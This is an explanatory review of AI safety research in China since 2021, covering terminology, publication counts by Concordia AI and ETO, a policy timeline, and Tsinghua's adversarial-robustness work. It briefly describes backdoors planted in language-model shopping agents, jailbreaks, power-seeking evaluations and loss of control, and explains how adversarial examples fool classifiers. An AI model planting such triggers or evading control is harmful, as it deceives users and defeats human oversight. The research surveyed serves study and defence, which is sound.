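# AI alignment and safety research in China since 2021, and its growth after ChatGPT

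## What counts as AI safety research in China, and who does it

AI safety research in China is the work that Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and companies do to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. Chinese computer scientists were already studying how to fool image-recognition systems, and how to prevent this, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, more of the work has dealt with large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can hold a conversation, write code and, as "agents", carry out tasks on a computer. Interest rose sharply in the two years after ChatGPT and may then have levelled off, according to *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of 2024 by Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that keeps the main database of Chinese papers in the field. The rise looks larger or smaller depending on what counts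 as safety, which is harder to settle in Chinese than in English.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese name of the field is 人工智能安全. The first four characters mean "artificial intelligence". The last two, pronounced *anquan*, mean both "safety" and "security", which engineers writing in English usually try to distinguish. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), borrows the rule that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. For example, if an attacker gets past the signature check on a car's software updates and alters how the car perceives the road, that is a security breach, and the crash that follows is a safety failure.

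Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, thinks Chinese researchers are aware of the difference between safety and security but have no easy way to write it down, so it drops out of titles, keywords and the indexes of standards. He wants authors to keep 安全 for safety and use 安保 for security, though he concedes that the names of existing laws and standards will not change soon. English usage is also inconsistent. As *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out, the *International AI Safety Report* treats malicious use as a matter of safety. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

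The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so a count based on English titles can miss relevant documents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of the Chinese *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*, whose translator noted the ambiguity and chose "security" for most of the document. TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity, later translated the same word as "safety" in the title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*. A search in Chinese finds both documents, but anyone who searches English titles for "AI safety" will find only the framework and may conclude that China took up a new subject in between.

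In July 2024, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight of AI 安全. Concordia AI noticed that the official English version translated the term as "safety", where earlier documents had used "security". An interviewee of China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, read the passage as the first at such a high level to treat AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than of content. That reading is based on the phrase's placement in a part of the text on public security, which is better evidence than the English word alone.

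TC260 uses the term very broadly in the newest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Its 安全 risks include models that invent facts, training that leaves a model poorly aligned, prompt injection attacks, illegal output, foreign countries cutting off chip supplies, and loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

Concordia AI writes "AI safety/security" where a Chinese text could mean either, but its own count of research is narrower. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) excludes autonomous weapons, data security, the physical security of computing sites, and the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. It includes misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and resistance to adversarial attack, topics that others might classify as security. It counts only "frontier" work,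 meaning research on the most capable general models and on narrow models with dangerous uses, such as biological design. Concordia AI acknowledges that this excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. A laboratory that studied the weaknesses of image classifiers for years before turning to chatbots will therefore look like a newcomer in the database.

### Content safety and the argument over it

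Much of what Chinese regulators ask for under 安全 is content safety, which means preventing a model from producing text or images that are illegal, politically prohibited, toxic or discriminatory. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) reports that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, when asked to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, gave a stock statement about the government's care for ethnic cultures and named no programmes.

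People disagree about how far the political meaning of "safety" crowds out the others. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of "AI safety commitments" (人工智能安全承诺). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a surprising consensus with foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophe. China Media Project objected that ten of the 17 had contributed to national standards that list breaches of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks. It concluded that the companies probably understood their pledge in the same way, with political security first. The overlap shows that the companies work under the political meaning, but they may have had others in mind too. The pledge also has a passage on frontier safety research into agents and robots, which would be odd in a purely political document. The wording is probably broad enough for both readings.

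### The kinds of research

Concordia AI sorts the technical papers by a scheme adapted from the American researcher Dan Hendrycks. *Alignment* is work on making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. For example, a group at Tianjin University studied whether developers can control a model's values across different languages. *Robustness* is a system's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are unusual or deliberately manipulated. The classic threat is the adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. An attacker can also tamper with an agent before it is used. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors, or hidden triggers, in agents built on language models and had substantial success against web-shopping agents.

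*Systemic safety* covers risks that arise around AI systems, such as cyberattacks, misuse in science and undetected synthetic media. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China, for example, built a test set for the misuse of AI in chemistry. *Monitoring* means finding out what a model can do and why. Part of it is evaluation, such as the Tianjin group's tests for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness" in language models. The rest is interpretability, which means trying to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings. A Peking University laboratory, for example, found that it could read states of belief from a language model's internal activations.

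These categories overlap, so any breakdown of papers by type is rough. For example, Concordia AI classifies "unlearning", which means removing unwanted knowledge from a trained model, as alignment. But some Chinese researchers use it to defend against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules), and that kind of defence counts as robustness.

Much alignment work starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers begin with a model that has already learned to continue text. They show people pairs of its answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score *r*. The scores are fitted so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives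 about 88%. The developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from where it began, because otherwise it tends to produce strange answers that only the reward model rates well. The procedure doesn't define "better". Raters can favour a clear explanation, a refusal to help with a poison or a politically correct phrase, so a paper on RLHF may be as much about making a product more pleasing, or about content safety, as about the risks of advanced AI.

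### Who does the work

University groups make up most of the field. Concordia AI identifies key groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, which it calls anchor authors and assumes guided the work. A group makes the list if at least one member has been an anchor author on three frontier safety papers. Most of the groups on the 2024 list were in Beijing and Shanghai, at universities including Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong. "Chinese" is a loose label even here, since the list also included Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and ByteDance researchers who did their safety work in the United States.

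Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most prominent of the state-backed laboratories. Its director, Zhou Bowen, also helps set standards as chair of a TC260 working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). The city governments of Shanghai and Beijing each founded a laboratory for AI safety and governance in 2024, but months later Concordia AI could find no news of activity at the Shanghai one.

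Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, ByteDance and the payments firm Ant Group are large companies that also build models, while Zhipu AI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax are start-ups whose business is building models. The number of company laboratories on Concordia AI's list of key groups rose from two to five between May and December 2024. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of conversations around the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, nonetheless concluded that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Impressions from a conference are weak evidence about any single company, but these are consistent with the small number of company laboratories on Concordia AI's list.

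The main government-linked testing body is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the industry ministry. In April 2024, it launched a safety benchmark with an industry association, the AI Industry Alliance. Companies register their models, and CAICT issues certificates. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding praises the regular updates but notes that CAICT does not name most of the models it tested.

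Concordia AI keeps the database, but it also takes part in the field by running its own tests of models and hosting a safety forum at WAIC. Much of what outsiders know about the field comes from Concordia AI, and its decisions about scope affect nearly every figure they quote.

### A short timeline

Concordia AI's reports supply most of the dates from 2023 and 2024.

- September 2021: A government expert committee publishes ethical norms for AI that include keeping it under human control.
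- **November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.**
- July 2023: China issues interim rules for public generative AI services.
- November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain.
- May 2024: Zhipu AI joins the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- July 2024: The Central Committee calls for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI.
- September 2024: TC260 publishes version 1.0 of its framework.
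- December 2024: Seventeen Chinese companies sign the domestic safety commitments.
- February 2025: China launches CnAISDA, a network it presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported.
- July 2025: CnAISDA hosts the first WAIC plenary focused on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.
- September 2025: TC260 publishes version 2.0, in which Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern over loss of control.
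- March 2026: TC260's working group on AI safety holds its first meeting.
- July 2026: President Xi Jinping attends WAIC for the first time.
- September 2026: The government issues version 3.0 at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week, as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) noted.
- October 2026: China proposes export controls on advanced AI, citing misuse and human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

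### Four measures of attention

Most of these entries record promises and official texts. They contain little about the papers Chinese researchers publish, the people and money Chinese institutions commit, or the safeguards that users and attackers encounter in released models. People also have these things in mind when they claim that China gives more attention to AI safety.

Papers are the easiest to count, and their number can grow without new funding, because a professor with a few students and a freely downloadable model can turn to safety without a new post or grant. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based English-language outlet, quotes a researcher named Fu who saw awareness of safety rise "noticeably" among his colleagues but did not expect his own work to guarantee him any career reward. During 2024 the number of key groups rose from 11 to 24 while the monthly output of papers held steady,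 and Concordia AI suggested that more researchers were making the subject their main work. Part of the increase may come from the counting method. If the three papers required can come from any point in the database, more people will qualify as the database covers a longer period.

A paper can count as safety research without making any Chinese product safer. Some of the best-known attacks on chatbots by Chinese researchers targeted Google's and OpenAI's models. Conversely, a company can tighten its filters to pass the official registration process without publishing anything about it.

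DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI all signed the December 2024 commitments, which set no timetable. In July 2025, CAICT released tests of 15 of their models for safety in coding. According to ChinAI's summary, it rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. These results show that a company's signature is a poor guide to how safe its models are. They don't prove that the commitments failed, because there is no comparable test from before the signing.

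In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that, in its latest round of tests, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Open models are harder to keep safe because anyone can download their weights. TC260 acknowledges in its 2026 framework that other people can weaken or remove the safety mechanisms after release, and that the developer has no way to repair every copy.

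## How many safety papers Chinese researchers publish

Two organisations count Chinese safety papers, and their totals differ widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, found 6,772 articles from 2019 to 2024. Concordia AI's monthly averages for the thirteen months from April 2023 add up to only about 130 papers. ETO tries to include everything near the subject, while Concordia AI includes only frontier work. ETO's count is better for measuring change after ChatGPT because it includes earlier years. Concordia AI's count starts in the spring after ChatGPT's release, but it sorts the papers by topic and is closer to what people usually worry about with advanced AI.

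### ETO's broad count

ETO draws its counts from its Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the group wrote a deliberately broad definition of AI safety, which includes security and related concerns, and used examples to train a machine-learning model to find the articles that meet it. Nobody checks most of the articles individually. ETO warns that the definition leaves room for interpretation and that the model sometimes picks the wrong articles, and it treats all its safety figures as estimates.

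ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, defines safety broadly. The prominent research clusters include data poisoning (tampering with the examples that a model learns from), algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and out-of-distribution detection (noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data). Researchers can do all of this work on a small image classifier. The broad definition helps in counting Chinese work because it includes security, so it matters less whether a translator chose "safety" or "security" for *anquan*.

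ETO's *The state of global AI research* counted about 1.2 million AI articles from 2017 to 2022, of which about 30,000 were on safety. Because safety articles are so rare, even a low rate of wrongly including other articles could inflate their count substantially. If, for illustration, the model wrongly labeled one in every 200 of the other articles as safety research, nearly 6,000 of the 30,000 would be mistakes. The effect on China's count would be larger, because China had 25% of all AI articles but only 12% of those on safety. About 1,500 of its roughly 3,600 safety articles would be mistakes. The real error rate may be much lower, and the model presumably also misses some safety articles, but China's total is more sensitive to this kind of error than America's.

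An article counts as Chinese if at least one author works at an organisation in China. A joint paper by researchers at Tsinghua and Stanford counts once for China and once for the United States. These are ETO's figures for the five countries with the most safety articles. An article is "highly cited" if it is among the 10% most cited of those published in the same year.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of world total | Highly cited articles | Share of highly cited |
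|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% | 100 | 2% |

Chinese output grew 365% from 2019 to 2024, to 4.65 times its 2019 level. That is equivalent to steady growth of about 36% a year, compared with about 11% for the United States. Over the full six years, the United States still published about 1.7 times as many articles as China. A country can also grow quickly from a low base and still publish few articles, as India's figure shows.

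### Did the growth begin with ChatGPT?

Comparing 2019 with 2024 does not show when the rise happened, but ETO's earlier updates help a little. ETO found that safety research worldwide grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, so the field had already quadrupled by the year ChatGPT appeared. In its next update, ETO reported growth of 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. The two rates are nearly the same, though. If both updates used comparable data, the number of articles rose by about the same percentage from 2022 to 2023 as from 2017 to 2018, but the later rise added many more articles because the field was already much larger.

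China's share of the world total was 12% in both of those updates and in the figures for 2019 to 2024. By this measure, Chinese safety research roughly kept pace with a fast-growing field. If Chinese output surged after ChatGPT, the surge would have been part of a worldwide one.

Subtracting one six-year total from the next is not a reliable way to work out how many papers Chinese researchers published in each year, because the American totals are inconsistent between updates. American authors had 30% of about 45,000 articles in 2018–2023, or roughly 13,500, but only 11,829 in 2019–2024. The second period drops 2018 and adds 2024, so American researchers would have had to publish less in 2024 than in 2018. Yet the same table shows American output rising by 66% from 2019. ETO has probably changed its collection of articles or its sorting model between updates. A change in how many articles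 lack information about where their authors work could also have lowered the figure. The steep fall in the American share over the three updates, from 40% to 30% to 21%, is therefore unreliable, and so is the constancy of the Chinese share.

### Citations and institutions

Chinese safety articles from 2019 to 2024 averaged 35.5 citations each, compared with 48.1 for American ones. Part of that gap is probably because Chinese output grew faster, so more of the Chinese articles are recent and have had less time to collect citations. Comparing each article only with others from the same year avoids this problem. By that measure, about 13.5% of Chinese safety articles were highly cited, meaning they ranked in the top tenth for their year, nearly the same as the 13.9% of American ones. America leads in volume, and its highly cited articles averaged 235 citations, compared with 172 for China's.

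Tsinghua University published 588 safety articles in the period, second in the world to Carnegie Mellon's 646. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body with research institutes across the country, came third with 494. Tsinghua led the world in highly cited articles, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. About a quarter of Tsinghua's safety articles were therefore in the top tenth by citations. In the figures for 2018 to 2023, Tsinghua ranked fifth and was the only institution in the top ten from outside the United States. Part of its rise may be due to changes in ETO's data.

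Among companies, Tencent came fifth with 162 articles, Alibaba sixth with 125 and Baidu tenth with 76. Together they account for about 5% of the Chinese total, or slightly less if they wrote some of the articles together. Each averaged more than 60 citations per article, well above the Chinese and American averages. None of the Chinese start-ups that now build leading models made the top ten, which is unsurprising for a period that began in 2019.

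Safety is a small part of Chinese AI research. For 2017 to 2022, China's shares work out to roughly 3,600 safety articles among 300,000 on AI, or 1.2%. The same calculation for the United States gives about 12,000 among 216,000, or 5.6%. ETO also found that American researchers were ahead in safety, while Chinese researchers put more of their effort into robotics and computer vision. The Chinese Academy of Sciences alone published nearly 20,000 AI articles in those six years. The sorting model's errors affect these percentages, but a modest error rate could not explain the gap. Correcting errors like the one in the illustration above would widen it, since that would remove a larger part of China's safety total than of America's.

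### What the English-only rule leaves out

ETO omits non-public research and articles that appear only in Chinese, though the exact rule is a little unclear. The survey of 2017 to 2022 includes articles with English titles "or" abstracts, while the following update uses "and" in one place and "or" in another. Many Chinese-language journals print an English title and abstract with each article, so the wording could affect a fair number of papers. For example, Zhao's Chinese-language article on the two meanings of *anquan* could be included or excluded.

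As ETO acknowledges, the rule makes China's total too low, but the undercount is probably larger in some fields than in others. Machine learning researchers want to publish at international conferences, which use English, so most of their technical work should be counted. Research on law, ethics and policy has a Chinese readership and is more likely to appear only in Chinese. Reports by bodies such as CAICT, the government-linked testing institute, may also be missing. If so, the count represents Chinese technical research better than the wider Chinese discussion of AI risk.

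The rule's effect on the growth rate is harder to determine. If Chinese researchers moved from domestic journals to English-language conferences after 2019, the count would rise without any additional research. If regulation led to a wave of Chinese-language writing on 安全, which seems plausible after the interim rules of July 2023, the count would exclude it and understate growth. Omitting non-public research matters most for companies, which can do safety work without publishing it.

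### Concordia AI's narrow count

Concordia AI wanted a smaller set of papers that it could be confident about. According to the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, its database includes preprints and published papers, so a paper can enter before anyone has reviewed it. Chinese authors must have made a "substantial contribution", which takes more judgement to apply than ETO's rule of one author at a Chinese organisation. The paper must also deal with a frontier system, which in practice means a large model or a model for scientific research.

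The edition classed GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not GPT-3. Among narrow systems, it included models for bioengineering but excluded the game-playing program AlphaGo and the protein-structure model AlphaFold as low-risk.

Concordia AI, with its narrow rules, seems to count fewer than one in ten of the papers that ETO would. If Chinese output in ETO's data grew at a steady rate, it would have reached about 2,100 articles in 2024, or about 175 a month. Concordia AI was finding nearly 15 a month at the start of that year. The comparison is rough because the two organisations use different collections of papers and different rules for which papers count as Chinese.

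Concordia AI identifies the groups behind the papers by their anchor authors, because senior researchers in computer science are usually listed last, after the students and junior colleagues who did most of the experiments. For the May 2024 list, a group needed three papers from the past year to count as "key". The method doesn't require a reputation survey, and anyone with the database can repeat it. But a laboratory head who is named on every paper will qualify easily, a single paper can count towards two or three groups, and a young group with two excellent papers doesn't qualify.

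Eleven groups passed the test in May 2024, among them these ten:

| Institution | Groups |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Conversational AI group, counted together with the Foundation Model Research Center; Natural Language Processing Lab |
| Peking University | Center for AI Safety and Governance, counted together with the PAIR laboratory; Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | GAIR laboratory; AI Security Lab |
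| Fudan University | Natural language processing group |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | The laboratory as a whole |
| Microsoft Research Asia | The laboratory as a whole |
| ByteDance | Responsible AI team |

The list was longer in October 2023, with 13 groups. Concordia AI then raised the minimum to three papers, removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023, merged two entries at Tsinghua and added four new groups. The number of key groups is a misleading measure of interest, because it fell while the monthly number of papers more than doubled and, in Concordia AI's view, more Chinese groups were taking up the subject.

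Concordia AI also tried to judge the quality of the groups. It looked for anchor authors who had won or nearly won a best-paper award at one of nine leading machine-learning conferences, or who ranked in the top 2% of their field in a citation-based index. Eight of the eleven groups had at least one such person. Concordia AI inferred that these groups' safety papers were likely to be good, but called its measures incomplete and lagging. The measures offer only modest support for that inference, because they reflect earlier research, often on other subjects, and skill in a field such as computer vision may not carry over to alignment.

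### From 6 papers a month to about 55

The database contained an average of 6 papers a month for the seven months to late 2023 and nearly 15 a month for the following six. Concordia AI's review of 2024 found that monthly output held steady that year. In July 2026, Concordia AI released a new edition of its annual report and an interactive website. Drawing on the annual report, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in a Bloomberg Opinion column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, that monthly output rose roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Nathan Labenz used the website for *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in which he put output at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026.

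These figures are roughly consistent. If output was 50 to 60 papers a month after a 60% rise, it was between 31 and 38 a month in June 2025. But if it stayed near 15 a month until the end of 2024, it must then have doubled in about half a year, faster than it grew afterwards. Output may really have surged in early 2025, or Concordia AI may have found more papers when it went back over the period.

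Labenz also described the output of 2023 as "a couple" of papers a month, which is lower than Concordia AI's figure of 6. He was speaking loosely about a chart he had seen on the website. He may have been thinking of the first months of 2023, which the 2024 edition did not cover, or the website may date or classify some papers differently. Concordia AI's figure is preferable because the organisation keeps the database and the figure is an average over a stated period. Labenz's summary of the growth, "more than 10x", is close to the ninefold rise from Concordia AI's 6.

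The choice of starting figure has a large effect on the growth rate, as a worked example shows. Suppose that output rose from 6 to 55 papers a month over the 36 months from mid-2023 to mid-2026. If growth is steady, the doubling time *T* is

*T* = 36 × ln 2 / ln(55/6) = 36 × 0.693 / 2.216 ≈ 11.3 months.

Ending at 50 or 60 instead of 55 changes the doubling time only slightly, to 11.8 or 10.8 months. Starting at 2 instead of 6, based on a careless remark about 2023, shortens it to 7.5 months and makes the field appear to grow about 50% faster than it did.

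Growth was also uneven. It was fastest in the winter after the database began and has been slower, though still rapid, for the past two years or so. The midpoints of the two periods in the 2024 edition are about six and a half months apart, so the rise from 6 to 15 implies a doubling time of about five months. The rise from 15 in early 2024 to 55 in mid-2026 implies a doubling time of between 15 and 16 months, and Thorbecke's figure of 60% in ten months gives about 15 months. ETO's broad count grew 36% a year, doubling in about 27 months.

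### How much of the rise is real?

Inclusion rules could account for some of the increase. Llama 2, which was free to download, was above the frontier line in the 2024 edition. If the line stays there, nearly any language model a student might use in 2026 is above it, and work that would once have used too small a model to qualify now passes. If Concordia AI raises the line as models improve, the test gets harder every year and the true growth is greater than the counts show. The word "frontier" suggests that the line moves. Comparing counts across several years requires the same rule throughout, or at least a recount of the early papers under the new rule.

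Groups that only appear to be new also inflate the count. When a group moves from image classifiers to chatbots, its output in Concordia AI's database goes from zero to its full level, even if the same people publish no more papers than before. The change of topic is arguably useful, but it doesn't increase the amount of safety research.

The rise in safety papers may partly reflect the general boom in papers on language models. If the number of Chinese language-model papers grew ninefold and the share dealing with safety stayed the same, the number of safety papers would also grow ninefold. Concordia AI's count is therefore best compared with the number of all Chinese papers on large models over the same three years. The nearest figures are ETO's for all AI research worldwide, which grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, and for research on language, which grew by 104%. Those years end just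 as the boom begins, so they provide a low baseline. A ninefold rise in three years is much faster than growth at the old rate, but it may not be much faster than the growth in language-model papers.

By ETO's broad count, there were 4.65 times as many Chinese safety articles in 2024 as in 2019. Worldwide, the number of AI articles of all kinds grew 2.2-fold in the five years to 2022. If total Chinese AI output grew at that rate between 2019 and 2024, the share devoted to safety roughly doubled. Chinese output may well have grown faster, particularly after ChatGPT, in which case the share rose less. For the share not to have risen at all, the number of Chinese AI papers would have had to more than quadruple in those five years.

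Chinese researchers are probably giving more attention to safety, both in absolute terms and as a share of their work, but the ninefold rise exaggerates the change. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* also concludes that technical safety research in China continues to grow, even though independent organisations have almost no money for it. The field can grow without such money because it is made up mostly of university groups. A count of papers probably includes a larger share of Chinese safety research than of American, because university groups publish most of their work as papers, while American non-profits publish some of theirs as reports and blog posts.

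Comparisons between the countries are weaker still for frontier research. Labenz asked AI chatbots how many papers the United States, or the English-speaking world, produced and got estimates from 50 to a few hundred a month. He concluded that the Chinese output was smaller by some multiple but not by an order of magnitude. The chatbots' figures were guesses rather than counts, and he offered them only as a rough point of comparison. ETO's ratio of 1.7 to 1 for the broader field is much better supported.

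### What the papers are about

In May 2024, alignment was the most common subject in Concordia AI's database. Researchers had moved beyond improving RLHF, which trains models on human preferences, to questions such as how to align several agents that work together and whose values a model should follow. Concordia AI judged robustness work to be strong, with papers on attacks against large models and groups of agents. Work on systemic safety included several ways to watermark a model's output so that people can recognise it later. Evaluations increasingly covered power-seeking and misuse in chemistry and biology, whereas earlier tests had focused on toxicity and bias.

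Interpretability made up a much smaller share than the other directions. Concordia AI attributed this partly to the frontier rule, which excludes papers on small networks. Interpretability researchers often choose small networks because there is less to trace, so China may have had more interpretability research in 2024 than the database suggests.

Interpretability research has become more visible since early 2024. The Cognitive Revolution highlighted two papers from March 2026, one on how language models represent moral distinctions internally and one on locating the parts of a model responsible for its safe behaviour. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a 2026 brief in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, also featured new papers on agent security and on mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the components inside a model that produce a behaviour.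 These examples don't show what share of safety papers are about interpretability. The number of interpretability papers has very likely risen, but their share may not have, because total output has grown by a factor of about 3.7 since early 2024 and interpretability papers would have had to grow as much to keep the same small share.

Small changes in any category's share are also hard to trust because the categories overlap. Concordia AI's scheme puts "trojans", another name for backdoors, under monitoring, but its 2024 edition describes work on backdoors in agents under robustness. *When Alignment Fails*, a paper from November 2025, studies adversarial attacks on models that control robots, which would normally count as robustness. The paper on locating safety components uses interpretability tools to study alignment, jailbreaks and backdoors together. Two careful people sorting the same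 month's papers could disagree about which category is largest.

### Has alignment overtaken robustness?

Alignment ranks first in the database, but this does not show that Chinese researchers have moved from robustness to alignment since ChatGPT, because the database has no papers from before April 2023 for comparison. The frontier rule also favors alignment. Most current alignment research qualifies because it developed alongside large language models, while most older robustness research is excluded because it studied image classifiers and other small models.

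A hypothetical university has one group that has published 20 robustness papers a year on image classifiers since 2021, and another that has published five alignment papers a year on language models since 2023. Concordia AI's database would include the alignment papers but none of the robustness papers. If the first group then moved half its work to chatbots, the database would show a sudden rise in robustness papers, even though the group was publishing as many as before.

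ETO's data would be a better basis for the comparison because its definition doesn't restrict model size and it includes articles from before ChatGPT. Its list of prominent clusters for 2017 to 2022 includes data poisoning and out-of-distribution detection, both close to robustness, but does not mention alignment. However, the list is worldwide and includes only some themes. Settling the question would require sorting the Chinese articles in a collection like ETO's by Concordia AI's categories, regardless of model size, and counting each category by year from about 2019. Until then, the best evidence on whether researchers moved from robustness to alignment, or added alignment to their existing work, comes from the publication records of individual groups.

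## Adversarial robustness before and after ChatGPT: Zhu Jun's group at Tsinghua and RealAI

The Statistical AI and Learning group (TSAIL) at Tsinghua University, led by the computer scientist Zhu Jun, was attacking and defending image classifiers in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Several of its researchers have since trained language models to refuse harmful requests. Dong Yinpeng, for example, belonged to the group's competition team in 2017 and was still writing papers with Zhu in 2025, on chatbot safety. The group applied many of its earlier methods to this work, though some, including its way of measuring an attack, did not suit language models.

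### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

The group's early work was on adversarial examples, for which researchers set a numerical limit on changes to the input. A digital colour image consists of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. The attacker may change all of these values, but none by more than this limit, which researchers call the perturbation budget and write as ε. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. In symbols, the attacker may replace the image *x* with any *x′* for which ‖*x′* − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε, where the left-hand side is the largest change to any single value.

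Such small changes can matter because there are so many of them. A classifier that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels receives about 150,000 values. Suppose, for simplicity, that its score for "cat" is a weighted sum of those values, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. Random noise barely affects the score, because most of the small changes cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can choose changes that all move the score in the same direction. The score then moves about 390 times (the square root of 150,000) as far as random noise of the same size would typically move it. Close to any one image, a neural network often behaves enough like a weighted sum for the attack to work.

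Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each image within the budget. The figure means little unless it is reported with the budget and the attack, and it is an upper limit, since a stronger attack might fool the model more often. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who set up the public leaderboard *RobustBench*, warned that researchers often overestimate robustness for this reason. They describe a retest of published defences with a stronger set of attacks, in which almost all of the scores fell.

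### First place in 2017

Google Brain organised a contest for the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) so that attacks and defences would be tested independently of the researchers who made them. Entrants sent in programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence on 5,000 images they had kept secret. The perturbation budgets ranged from 4/255 to 16/255. Attackers could neither inspect the defences nor test images on them beforehand, so they had to make images that would fool classifiers in general. This is possible because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, a property called transferability.

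TSAIL came first in all three tracks, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), which Zhu and his teammates co-wrote with the organisers. In the track where any wrong answer counted, the group's attack fooled the defences 78% of the time. In the track that required a particular wrong answer, it succeeded 40% of the time, still the best of 65 entries. The group's defence used a second neural network to clean up the image before it reached the classifier. The group trained the cleaning networks on 14 kinds of attack and averaged the output of four classifiers, according to its paper *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017).

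This defence classified 95.3% of the altered images correctly, the best result among 107 entries. But its accuracy was only 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it, a weakness that *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) pointed out when discussing the contest. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th. Worst-case accuracy is arguably the better measure of security, because a real attacker can try several attacks and keep the one that works. The contest ranked entries by average accuracy, so TSAIL's win is stronger evidence of the group's skill than of its defence's safety.

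### RealAI and the demand for robust models

Commercial interest in this work came from systems that act on what they recognise. A car that misreads a road sign may not stop, and a face-recognition system that accepts the wrong face may unlock a phone or approve a payment. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues named driving, healthcare and finance as the uses that made the subject urgent. In the same year, Dong, Zhu and co-authors from Tencent published an attack that needed only a face-recognition system's yes-or-no decisions.

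RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua in 2018 with Zhu as chief scientist, commercialized the research by selling tools for testing AI systems and protecting them from attack. In 2021, it announced that its staff had unlocked 19 Android phones by wearing glasses with a printed adversarial pattern. Physical attacks like this are harder than digital ones because the attacker has less control over the model's input, which changes with the lighting and camera angle. The demonstration was also good advertising for RealAI, which had a commercial interest in showing that phones need protection.

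Customers were therefore paying for robustness years before Chinese developers had chatbots to align. A bank can estimate what it would lose to fraud and compare that with the price of a better face-recognition system, but it has no similar way to estimate the financial value of research into loss of control.

### How adversarial training works

The most successful defence in the group's benchmarks is adversarial training, in which a model practises on adversarial examples made specially for it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, write its objective in a form that goes back to earlier American work:

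min over *w* of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D [ max over ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*x′*, *y*; *w*) ]

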